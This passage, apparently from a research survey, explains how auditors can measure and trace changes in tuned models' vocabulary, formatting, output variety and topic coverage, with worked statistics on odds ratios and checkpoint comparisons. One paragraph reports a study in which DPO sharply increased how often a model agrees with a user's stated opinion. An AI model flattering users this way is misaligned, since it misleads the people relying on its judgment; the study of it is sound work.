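| Casual language | LMArena | 12% | 60% | 0.02 |
| Casual language | PRISM | 17% | 35% | −0.05 |

The gap between 60% and 2% reflects how often the two answers in a pair differed in bold and italics, not how much people liked the formatting. When they had a choice, PRISM's raters may have liked it more than LMArena's voters did, but PRISM's win rate is based on only about 160 pairs and has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Findeis and colleagues think formatting probably varied so much less in PRISM because of the subjects of the conversations. The two datasets also used different models, which could contribute to the gap.

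If a developer pooled the two samples, about 6,000 of the 6,160 pairs that differ in bold and italics would come from LMArena. The model would learn when to use bold almost entirely from LMArena's prompts, and might then use it the same way when answering a question about abortion or a family quarrel. PRISM contains many such conversations, but too few of its pairs differ in bold to do much to correct this.

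Casual language presents a different problem because the preferences about it conflict, as Movva and colleagues also found for an informal tone. Findeis and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so an auditor would have to compare answers to value-laden questions before and after tuning to see whether bold type or casual language became more common.

The source of the labels also matters here, though less than the prompts do. In MultiPref, people and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same pairs of answers. The strength for bold and italics was between 0.15 and 0.17 for the four sets of human labels and 0.21 for GPT-4 Turbo's. A developer who replaces human raters with a model may therefore get a stronger push towards formatting from the same prompts and answers.

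### Chat templates and variety

A tuned model may also give similar answers each time it gets the same prompt. Detecting this requires more than one answer per prompt. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) collected many answers per prompt in *The Price of Format* and found that the chat template itself reduces variety.

They tested five tuned models on nine tasks, with the full template and with the bare instruction. For six tasks, each model wrote ten answers to each of 512 prompts. The researchers turned the answers into embeddings and averaged one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers to the same prompt. Ten identical answers would score zero. For the other three tasks, such as writing a random news item, each model wrote 1,024 answers. GPT-4o extracted a label from each answer, such as its topic, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels, which is zero if every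 answer has the same label. (The paper defines this score so that it can't exceed 1 but prints values as high as 4.8, so it is safest to compare scores only within a task.)

The instruction alone produced more varied answers than the same instruction inside the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's variety score was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced it. Asking for creativity within the template raised the score on a similar task only from 0.20 to 0.23.

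The template also helps the model do what it was trained to do. Yun and colleagues ran their own SFT on Llama-3.2-3B using a template, then tested that checkpoint with and without the template. Removing the template raised its score on a story-writing task from 0.42 to 0.55, but lowered its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 39% to 24%. It also made the model's travel and book recommendations less varied. Some of the extra variety elsewhere may therefore come from a model working outside its usual format.

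This complicates any comparison between a base model and a tuned one. The base model normally gets plain text and the tuned model gets its template, so a loss of variety could come from the change in weights, the change in prompt, or both. The effect also appeared in Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had only SFT, so it isn't specific to preference tuning. An auditor can separate the causes by running the SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints both with and without the template. If preference tuning reduced variety, the preference-tuned checkpoint should show less variety than the SFT checkpoint under the same prompt format.

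### Does each model have its own style?

Rudnicka and Juzek argue that language models have individual styles as well as a shared one, much as speakers of one language have personal habits, although researchers often describe "AI language" as if all models wrote alike. They used existing texts from six models, most of them from 2024, and gave the same prompts to six more models in 2026. Each model wrote up to 1,000 texts on each of four topics, including climate and health misinformation.

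In the health texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30,612 contractions per million words, about 25 times as many as GPT-5.4 Mini's 1,236. Across all topics, 46% of Claude's texts opened with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5.4 Mini's. To see how much of such a difference could be noise, Rudnicka and Juzek ran one of the older models, Mistral-7B, twice more. Its contraction rate was about 25% higher than in the original texts, which is small compared with the 25-fold difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini.

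Their broadest test gives more support to a shared style that changes over time. They used principal component analysis to compare how often the models used 150 common words. The main pattern, which accounted for 37.6% of the variation, separated older models from newer ones better than it separated model families. The older models wrote in a formal style full of abstract nouns, while the newer ones were more direct and argumentative. The one exception among the newer group was Mistral-Nemo, which dates from mid-2024. Reinhart and colleagues' finding about nominalizations, which came partly from GPT-4o, fits the older style, so an auditor shouldn't assume it describes current models.

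*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) appears to contradict the claim that each model has its own style. It compared models with 12 *New York Times* writers and found that the models differed very little from one another in the grammatical constructions they used. The writers differed from each other more than a writer typically differed from a model. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different features. Two models can use the same grammatical constructions even if one writes "do not" and the other "don't". Rudnicka and Juzek also found more variation between people than between models, in a rough comparison with human texts on other prompts.

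An auditor who tests only grammar could miss a large change in contractions or disclaimers, and a checklist of one model's habits may not suit another. Rudnicka and Juzek name raters' preferences as one possible source of a model's style, along with its training data and the developer's system prompts. Because they compare finished models, they can't tell these sources apart.

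## Measuring which topics answers raise or leave out

Tuning can also change which topics a model's answers cover. A model might recommend solar power nearly every time someone asks about climate change and hardly ever mention nuclear power. No single answer would reveal this, since each one may be sensible on its own. An auditor has to collect many answers to the same question from the model before and after tuning, and count how often each topic appears.

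### Three changes that look alike

Suppose 100 answers to a question about climate policy raise four topics between them. The table shows how many answers mention each topic before tuning and after each of three changes.

| | Renewable energy | Energy efficiency | Nuclear energy | Economic reform | Topics per answer | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 3.6 |
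| Fewer topics per answer | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Fewer topics across answers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Different ranking | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 2 | 3.6 |

The effective number of topics is e^H, where H = −Σ q · ln q and q is a topic's share of all mentions. Four equally common topics would score 4.

When each answer covers fewer topics, each user hears about fewer of them, but users as a group still hear about them all. If every answer covers the same two topics, however, nobody hears about nuclear energy. A diversity score alone would not detect a change in the ranking of topics, because the amount of variety stays the same. Counting one topic can also mislead. In the second row, economic reform falls from 20% of answers to 10% only because the answers became narrower, not because the model shifted toward other topics. An auditor should therefore report the number of topics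 per answer, the variety across answers, and the ranking of topics.

### Collecting and labelling the answers

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, applied this kind of count to climate change. They combined four adjectives, four nouns and four goals into 64 versions of one question, one of which asked for "the best concrete solution" to survive climate change. Each of 29 models gave 50 one-sentence answers to every version, at temperature 1.0 and with a limit of 100 tokens, for a total of 92,800 answers.

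Most of the models came from eight open families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. For each family, the researchers compared a base model of roughly 8 billion parameters, its post-trained version, and a much larger post-trained model. They also included ClimateGPT, which specialises in climate questions, and four fast models from major developers, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano.

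Finding omissions requires repeated sampling. A topic that appears in 5% of a model's answers has about a 92% chance of turning up at least once in 50 samples, but a topic that appears in 1% has only about a 40% chance. If a topic never appears in 50 answers, its true rate could still be as high as 6%.

For the labelling, GPT-5 mini first extracted short key terms, such as "carbon tax", from each answer, which produced 95,568 different terms. The researchers turned a random 12,000 of these into embeddings and ran a clustering algorithm on them. They then merged, split and named the clusters by hand, ending with 48 topics. A program compared each remaining term with the 20 most similar terms that already had a topic, and assigned it a topic shared by at least 30% of them. This worked for 97.5% of the terms, and the researchers discarded the rest.

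As with the inventory of training prompts, clustering can't find topics that never appear in the answers, so an auditor also needs an outside list of expected topics, perhaps from a textbook or a policy review.

Peter and colleagues checked the labels by hand at two points. In 195 answers, GPT-5 mini found 94% of the key terms that a person marked, compared with 70% for Llama 3.1 70B, and the terms it missed were not concentrated in any one topic. Later they relabelled about ten terms per topic without seeing the program's choice, and agreed with it 88% of the time. Some disagreements were matters of judgment, such as "buy less plastic", which the program labelled degrowth and the human labelled individual action.

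Ten terms are enough to estimate overall accuracy but not to judge accuracy on one topic. If seven of ten are right, the true accuracy for that topic could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. An auditor should check many more terms for any topic that will feature in the conclusions, even if several models supply the labels. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models label the same questions on 15 features, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.57 overall and ranged from 0.30 to 0.82 across features. Many of those features, such as how unwelcome an honest answer would be, are harder to judge than a topic, but the disagreement is still a reason not to treat one model's labels as the truth.

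The auditor should also check the terms in each topic, because the topic's name may not describe them all accurately. Common terms under "alternative economic system" include "basic income" but also "green finance", which is not a radical idea. In a second study, on poverty, Peter and colleagues got one topic for "universal basic income" and another for "ubi", whose most common terms include "universal basic income (ubi)". If a model merely started adding the abbreviation, one topic could fall and the other rise.

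An ambiguous word in the question can add a topic to the answers. One post-trained OLMo model, asked for the best "concrete" solution, recommended a reinforced concrete structure. A topic on materials included terms such as "low-carbon concrete" and "fly ash", and some of them are probably there because of this double meaning. If tuned models misread the word more often than base models, the count will show a shift in topic that has nothing to do with climate policy. Reading a few dozen raw answers before labelling would catch the problem.

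### Modelling how often a topic appears

For each topic, the researchers counted how many of the 50 answers to a prompt mentioned it and fitted a Bayesian mixed model. It treats the count as 50 draws with probability p, where

log[p/(1 − p)] = α + β_tuned · T + β_large · L + family + prompt

T is 1 for the smaller post-trained models and L is 1 for the large ones. Both are 0 for base models, so α sets the level for base models. β_tuned and β_large are log-odds ratios that compare each kind of post-trained model with the base models. The last two terms give each model family and each version of the question its own starting level. Without them, a wording that leads to answers about flood barriers, or a family whose answers always mention forests, would add noise to the comparison. The Bayesian fit gives each β a credible interval, a range of values that are plausible given the data.

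The formula uses the same tuning effect for a topic in all eight families. If nuclear energy came up more often after tuning in three families and less often in five, the formula would give one average shift, possibly with too narrow an interval. An auditor with several families should let the tuning effect vary by family and report each one separately.

As in one of the vocabulary studies, the prompt changed along with the model. The post-trained models got an instruction, "In a sentence, describe...", while the base models got an opening to continue, "If I had to describe...". The paper mentions adding chat markers only for OLMo, so the other small post-trained models may have run without their usual template. An auditor could estimate the effect of the wording by also giving the post-trained models the base models' prompt.

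### Which topics rose and fell

After post-training, renewable energy came up much more often in answers, while nuclear energy, alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches (which include collective action and systemic change) came up less often. For example, one base Gemma model produced an answer in favor of a social transformation that treats climate change as a problem of justice, while its post-trained version produced one in favor of renewable energy and carbon capture.

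Shorter answers may explain part of the decline. Peter and colleagues describe the post-trained answers as more concise, and the second row of the earlier table shows that covering fewer topics per answer lowers the frequency of every topic. But shorter answers can't explain why renewable energy came up more often.

The results for nuclear energy also depend on the model. The four fast commercial models mentioned it much more often than the other post-trained models, and they also promoted carbon pricing more. Without access to the base versions, nobody outside the companies can tell whether post-training made these models mention nuclear energy more often or whether they already mentioned it often before. Either way, an auditor can't assume that a tuned model avoids the subject.

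The researchers measured overall variety by pooling the key terms from a model's 50 answers to a prompt and averaging the distance between their embeddings. Base models had the most varied terms, and large post-trained models had less variety than small ones. Asking the commercial models to brainstorm 15 ideas before answering increased their variety, but the answers still almost never mentioned economic and political solutions.

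The poverty study repeated the method with the eight base models and the large post-trained ones. The average distance between terms fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Reskilling and universal basic income became more common, with log-odds ratios of 2.4 and 3.3, while landlord reform (−3.1) and pension reform (−3.3) became less common. In the climate results, post-training reduced an economic topic in which "basic income" was a common term. The term's rise here suggests that post-training does not suppress economic reform in general, and that whether it favours an idea depends on the question.

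### What a log-odds ratio of 3.8 means

Peter and colleagues report a log-odds ratio of 3.8 for renewable energy in the large post-trained models, which means the odds of a mention are about 44.7 times as high as in the base models (e^3.8 ≈ 44.7). They describe the topic as 44.7 times more likely to appear, but the figure compares odds, not probabilities. Converting the base models' probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying by 44.7, and converting back gives the probability for the post-trained models.

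| Prevalence in the base model | Odds | Odds × 44.7 | Prevalence afterwards | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.45 | 31% | 31 times |
| 20% | 0.25 | 11.2 | 92% | 4.6 times |
| 50% | 1 | 44.7 | 98% | 2 times |

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the topic is rare both before and after. If a topic starts at 20%, multiplying its odds by 44.7 can't make it 44.7 times as likely, because a fivefold increase would already bring it to 100%. For nuclear energy, the paper gives a log-odds ratio of −2, which multiplies the odds by 0.135. That would lower a topic from 20% to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.14%.

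The odds ratio also applies within a single family and version of the question. Suppose renewable energy starts at a prevalence of 1% under one wording and 50% under another, and the odds ratio for each wording is 44.7. Its average prevalence rises from 25.5% to about 64%, but the odds ratio between those averages is only 5.3. Reporting the average prevalence before and after, next to the odds ratio, is clearer.

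The 3.8 figure reflects model size as well as post-training, because it compares large post-trained models with small base models. In some families it also reflects a change of release. Mistral's base model, for instance, was the 7B version 0.3, and its large model was Mistral Medium 3.1. The effect for the small post-trained models is a better estimate of what post-training did. The shift towards renewable energy was stronger in the large models, but isolating the effect of size would require base and post-trained versions at both sizes, from the same release, so that the auditor could compare the change from tuning in each pair. The poverty study has no small post-trained models, so all its ratios combine the effects of size and post-training.

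### Earlier evidence from book reviews

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) had already compared the variety of model answers with that of human writing. They chose 742 books from the review site Goodreads, took ten human reviews of each, and had several models write up to ten usable reviews of the same books. A classifier scored each review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books whose average score was above 0.95, meaning nearly every review was favourable.

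| Who wrote the reviews | Books with almost only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, made from Llama 2 with SFT | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, tuned with RLHF | 82.1% |

The base model is a useful comparison because ten people will naturally disagree more than one model sampled ten times. The Llama 2 base model's verdicts were nearly as mixed as those of the Goodreads users, so sampling from a single model doesn't explain the uniform praise. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat learned from different data, so the table doesn't show how much SFT and RLHF each contributed.

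These figures measure opinion. To measure topics, Wu and colleagues used a program that assigns each review to one of about 2,000 themes, then calculated the entropy of the themes for each book. Ten reviews on ten different themes would score 2.3, and ten on the same theme would score zero. Llama 2 Chat's reviews covered a narrower range of themes per book than the human reviews. Its ranking of themes also differed, and a theme with keywords such as "rob" and "kill" was clearly rarer than in human reviews. Wu and colleagues suspect RLHF caused these differences, but they compared a tuned model with people, so the results don't show when the change happened. Because the program assigns only one theme to each review, the method also can't detect whether each review covers fewer subjects.

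Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as one of ten named people lowered the share of books whose reviews were almost wholly positive from 82.1% to 58.1%, still far above the human figure. More randomness in sampling didn't solve the problem either. At a temperature of 1.5 with no filter on unlikely tokens, only about half of the model's reviews were coherent enough to use.

### Favourite topics when the question leaves a choice

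A simpler test is to let the model pick the topic. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) used eight prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", including others about sports, philosophers and inventions. For each prompt, they sampled 50 answers from a base model and 50 from its instruct version, at temperature 1. On all eight prompts, the instruct model named fewer different topics, and its most common topic appeared more often than the base model's did. Each answer has one main topic, so the test measures narrowing across answers directly and needs little labelling. Both models must write the same number of answers, because the number of different topics grows with the number of samples.

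G. and Lindsey also found signs that the instruct model settles on a topic before it writes the first word. When they began its answer with a food such as haggis, its next words were less predictable than when the prompt had asked about haggis. An auditor who supplies the opening words of an answer may therefore interfere with the topic choice they want to measure.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) had 16 models from four families continue fragments that specified no topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", without a chat template. The 36 fragments produced 256,000 texts, and a language model labelled the subject of each. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6% of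 texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen's models often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

These differences in ranking between families can't be attributed to tuning, because the study doesn't compare the models with their base versions and the families also learned from different pretraining data. The labelling model, GPT-OSS-120B, was one of the 16 models, but Kwon and Zou found the same main patterns with other labellers.

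The test omits the chat template, which limits what it can show about ordinary use. With a template, models often reply to such a fragment by asking what the user wants to discuss. The method is better suited to finding leads, such as an unexpected amount of religious text, which an auditor can follow up with ordinary questions. A model that rarely writes about a topic may still answer questions about it well. GPT-OSS wrote about law in under 0.2% of its texts, but Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the other models on legal tests. Training may also have included prompts about topics that are rare in the answers, and checking this requires a separate test.

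### Whether users prefer the narrower range

People may want answers that cover fewer topics. The climate prompts asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution in one sentence, and a model that gives a mainstream answer each time has arguably followed the instruction. Wu and colleagues found a clear benefit of narrowing in programming, where GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet used a smaller range of algorithms than human programmers but were more than twice as likely to be correct. Peter and colleagues accept that post-training should remove some material, such as toxic views, and that variety is not a goal in itself.

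Their objection is that society needs political and economic solutions to climate change as well as technical ones, and that models used by millions could draw attention away from the political and economic ones. They didn't test whether reading such answers changes what people think. Ordinary preference data can't be used to rebut the objection, because a rater compares two answers and never sees that the other 48 make the same recommendation. Because a weak KL penalty lets tuning exaggerate modest preferences, the amount of narrowing is also a poor measure of how strong people's preferences are.

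A narrow default does less harm if users can override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. To test whether tuning preserves this flexibility, they used everyday decisions that set one cultural value against another, such as individualism against collectivism, and trained models towards one side with SFT, DPO or RLHF. The models soon took that side by default, even on questions about work and family, which the training had left out. With more training, they also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to.

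The models often could no longer tell which answer matched the other side. Dierking and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 some extra training in recognising both sides. Its ability to follow instructions for either side rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while its default stayed largely the same. A narrow default and a loss of flexibility are therefore separate problems. The experiment used one-sided training on values, so it doesn't show how much flexibility an ordinary chat model loses in choosing topics.

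To test the defence, an auditor could show users pairs of answers to the same question, matched for length and quality. In some pairs, one answer would recommend renewable energy and the other a topic that became rare, such as economic reform. With 400 choices, the margin of error is about five percentage points. But even if only 60% chose renewable energy, giving everyone that answer would please more people than giving the two answers in a 60/40 split. The decisive pairs would compare an answer that covers only the popular topic with an equally long one that covers both. The defence would hold for that question if users mostly chose the narrower answer, but if they mostly chose the broader one, tuning would have removed something they wanted.

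The auditor should also ask the tuned model directly for economic reforms and compare the quality of its answers with those from the checkpoint from before tuning. Users who prefer a narrow answer at first may still want a good answer when they ask for an alternative.

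## Tracing a change to preference tuning

An auditor who has measured a change in words, format or topics still has to find its cause. Comparing a base model with its finished chat version can't show whether preference tuning caused the change, because the two also differ in SFT, safety training and the chat template. SFT answers often come from other models with their own stylistic patterns, and safety training may teach stock phrases for refusals and warnings.

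Changing only the prompt template can reverse a conclusion about what a training stage did. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) measures how much of a user's informality a model copies. The base version of OLMo-2-7B scored 0.413 with the chat template but only 0.023 when the prompt was laid out as a transcript. After SFT, the model scored 0.039 with the chat template. SFT therefore appears to have removed nearly all the copying when compared with the first base score, but to have slightly increased it when compared with the second. The effect of preference tuning, the next stage, is easier to interpret because the checkpoints before and after it were tested with the same template. Preference tuning reduced the copying of informal style in all ten series of checkpoints tested, and the copying of British spelling in nine.

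The table lists five checks that help to find a cause, starting with the weakest evidence.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare checkpoints stage by stage | When the change appeared | What in that stage caused it |
| Search the training data | Whether the model had examples to learn from | Whether it learned the habit from them |
| Score matched answers with and without the word | Whether the reward model favours the word | Where that preference came from and how much it affected training |
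| Ask raters | Whether people favour the word when little else differs | Whether the original raters did too |
| Retrain with one thing changed | Whether that thing causes the change | Whether other models would react the same way |

### The Triangulated Preference Shift

When a developer releases only a base model and a chat model, an auditor can at least set aside the words that the base model already overused. Juzek and colleagues designed the Triangulated Preference Shift for this purpose, as a companion to their Lexical Alignment Score. It uses the same smoothed prevalence ℓ(w), the share of 50-token windows that contain a word w, for human (H), base (B) and instruct (I) texts:

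wTPS(w) = min( ℓ_I − ℓ_H, ℓ_I − ℓ_B ) − max( 0, ℓ_B − ℓ_H )

The first term is positive only if the instruct model uses the word more than both people and the base model do. The second term subtracts any overuse by the base model. Suppose a word appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of instruct windows. The score is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. If the word appeared in 18% of base windows instead, the score would be 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06.

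In the first example, post-training raised the word's prevalence by eight percentage points, but the score is only 0.06. The base model's overuse lowers the score twice, once directly and once by narrowing the gap between the instruct and base models. The score therefore works better as a cautious filter than as an estimate of how much post-training added. It removes "suggest" from the top of the list because the base models overused the word as much as the instruct models did. "Furthermore" keeps almost all of its Lexical Alignment Score (0.075 of 0.077), while "these" drops from 0.162 to 0.112.

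Juzek and colleagues also scored whole collections of text. The instruct texts scored higher than the base texts in all six model families, 1.73 times as high for Falcon-3 and 1.19 times as high for Llama-3.1. Some increase is almost guaranteed, because the formula gives high scores to the words that the instruct model uses more.

Despite its name, the measure can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Ming and colleagues, who use the same formula, acknowledge that it doesn't separate instruction tuning from preference optimization or establish a cause. An auditor who has the SFT checkpoint could use that checkpoint in place of the base model. A high score would then point to a change that appeared after SFT.

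### Comparing checkpoints stage by stage

Testing intermediate checkpoints can show that the obvious explanation for a change is wrong. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Parikh then put the same request to Olmo 3.1 32B about 200 times after each stage of training. "Serendipity" made up 0% of the base model's answers, 14% of the SFT checkpoint's, 7% of the DPO checkpoint's, and 2% of the final model's. Someone who compared only the base and final models would see a small rise and might blame preference tuning, even though preference tuning made the word less common.

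SFT also produced the largest change on 96 prompts that asked for one-word answers, most of them like "Name a tree". The share of answers that matched the most popular answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% after SFT, then to 58% after DPO. Part of the increase after SFT came from learning to answer at all, because the base model was continuing raw text. To allow for this, Parikh compared the probabilities that each checkpoint gave to about six popular answers per category. The base model already ranked the most popular answer first in 68% of categories. SFT mostly strengthened these existing preferences, leaving that figure unchanged but raising the answer's average share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58.

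Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through three versions of Olmo 3 7B. Think's SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models, while Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. They generated 16 answers from each checkpoint to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

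| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

DPO removed 23 percentage points of variety from Instruct but only four from Think, although both versions drew their DPO prompts from the same pool. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little variety left to lose after SFT. If so, the effect of preference tuning depends on the model that SFT produced as well as on the preference prompts.

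Other differences between Instruct and Think confound this comparison. Unlike Think's, Instruct's preference data included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. Instruct's SFT also started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so its 62% reflects two rounds of SFT. The second round restored some of the variety lost in the first. The researchers conclude only that the point at which variety falls differs with the training data.

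Think's stories lost variety in meaning but not in wording. The average distance in meaning between them fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20, while a measure of variety in their word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. An auditor therefore can't use evidence about which stage narrowed the topics to decide which stage changed the vocabulary. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions.

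Other traits change most at different stages of training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measures how much more often a model agrees when the user has stated an opinion. In Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT did most to introduce "serendipity", but the increase in agreement grew most sharply at DPO, from 19 to 42 points. The starting checkpoint also matters. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before correcting themselves. Reinforcement learning made the word about 2.5 times as frequent when applied directly to the Olmo 3 base model, but only about 15% more frequent in the Think version, where it followed SFT and DPO.

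### Searching the training data

Once the auditor knows the training stage where a habit appeared, the next step is to look for the habit in that stage's data. Parikh found "serendipity" in only 395 of Olmo's 2.15 million SFT examples. In the examples that teach the model to use software tools, an invented random-word tool returned "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. These examples may have taught the model that "serendipity" is what people mean by a random word, but Parikh notes that the evidence is only correlational.

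For preference tuning, this means comparing how often the word appears in preferred and rejected answers. But equal rates wouldn't rule out preference tuning as the cause, since the squeezing effect can make phrases more likely even if they appear in neither answer.

Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models. Juzek and Ward (2024) had to work around this in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, which looks for the cause of 21 overused words. Each word had become much more common in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious explanation, and ChatGPT-3.5 used it more often than human authors did. They considered possible causes including the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data, the model's architecture, its algorithms, the request for scientific writing, and RLHF.

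Juzek and Ward first checked whether the words were common in the kinds of text that models learn from. The words were far rarer in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts. This makes pretraining data a less likely explanation, but these collections were only stand-ins for ChatGPT's pretraining data, which OpenAI hasn't released. The researchers also had no access to ChatGPT's SFT data.

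To test the role of architecture, the researchers gave human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them to Llama 2 Base and Llama 2 Chat. They measured per-word entropy, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model.

| Abstracts | Llama 2 Base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable than the human ones only for the Chat version. The two versions share an architecture, so architecture can't explain the difference. Juzek and Ward concluded that fine-tuning and RLHF might be important, but the test can't show which of the two matters more. ChatGPT's abstracts also differ from human ones in many ways besides the 21 words. The researchers found no evidence that architecture or training data caused the overuse, but they suspect that both have some influence.

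### Scoring matched answers

An auditor can test a habit directly by using a reward model to score two versions of an answer that differ only in that habit. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) did this for the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as human writers, and 52.8% of the 307 uses the researchers examined were correct but unnecessary.

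The researchers rewrote each answer so that "not X, but Y" became "Y, not X", which keeps the content and changes mainly the order. Five reward models then scored both versions. Where the construction was unnecessary, three of the models scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. This preference held (73% to 78%) among pairs with identical scores for general quality. The fourth model had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth preferred the rewritten version.

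Reward models disagree, so an auditor needs the one the developer used. The five reward models in this study were public, so the result shows that reward models can acquire such a preference, but not that one caused the habit in the commercial models. In models with open checkpoints, Peng and colleagues found that both SFT and preference optimization tended to make the construction more common.

Developers who replace human raters with language models should run the same check on the judge model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 preferred sentences that reject X and assert Y to versions that kept only Y, even when the context gave no reason to reject X. Its average score was 0.63, where 0.5 is a tie, and GPT-6.1-sol's was 0.52. Neither judge scored the construction higher when the context gave a reason to reject X.

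The same test works for single words if the auditor replaces a suspect word with a close synonym, such as "crucial" with "important", in many answers on different subjects. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it audited its rewards, as the next section describes. With DPO, the auditor can instead calculate each version's implied reward from the tuned and reference models. The result measures what the tuned model learned rather than what the raters wanted.

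### Asking raters

If people don't favour the word when the answers are otherwise alike, the reward model's preference for it probably came from something else. In a small test of this in their first study, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India to compare abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without the overused words. After exclusions, 607 ratings of 30 pairs remained. Participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference was not significant.

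The word "delve" may have been the reason. In half of the pairs, the version with overused words had "delve" in its first sentence, and participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they slightly preferred the version with overused words, again without a significant difference. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with chatbots. They also found a flaw in their materials. They had told ChatGPT to include particular words, which makes an abstract worse when a word such as "surpasses" doesn't fit its content.

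In the second experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Llama 3.2-3B Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords, without being forced to include the overused words. The researchers kept versions of 90 to 110 words and removed any that contained "delve" or another of the 21 best-known overused words. They scored the rest by adding up each word's percentage increase in use from Llama Base to Llama Instruct, divided by 1,000. They then paired each abstract's highest- and lowest-scoring versions and chose 30 pairs with large score differences and similar lengths.

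They recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each person saw 20 of the pairs. Participants preferred the word-rich version in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions (chi-square test, p < 0.01).

That test treats every rating as independent, although the ratings came from only 30 pairs and each person rated many of them. The researchers also ran a regression that allows for differences between pairs and between people. It estimated the average at 0.524 with a z of 33.2, but this z compares the average with zero instead of 0.5, which would be an even split. The z implies a standard error of about 0.016 and a 95% interval of roughly 49.3% to 55.5%. The results are therefore consistent with a slight preference for such words, but with so few pairs, new abstracts might show none.

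The researchers excluded 46.8% of the participants, mostly for missing instructions hidden in the text to check whether they were reading. They report that earlier online studies lost similar shares. Removing careless answers normally makes a result more reliable, but here it may also have removed people who behave like real raters. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality because checking the content takes longer. If so, the people who skimmed might have shown the strongest preference for those words. Or they might have clicked at random, so it would help to see the results with and without them.

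The experiment tested groups of words together, so it can't show which individual words people liked. "Nuanced" alone adds 8.3 points to a version's score, more than the word-rich versions' average total of 7.2. Yet participants chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and say it needs more data. But it counts against the simplest explanation of the Llama results, because these raters may have disliked the word with the largest percentage increase. They may have recognised it as a chatbot word, which raters working before ChatGPT could not have done.

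The word-rich versions may have differed in other ways, such as sentence structure, but the researchers saw no clear pattern when they read the pairs. A stronger test would change one word at a time in a few hundred texts and analyse the results by text as well as by rating.

### Does raters' regional English explain "delve"?

A popular explanation for language models' frequent use of "delve" is that companies hire raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word is supposedly more common. Alex Hern made this argument in a 2024 newsletter for *The Guardian*. It is right only if the word is more common in the raters' English and the raters prefer answers that contain it.

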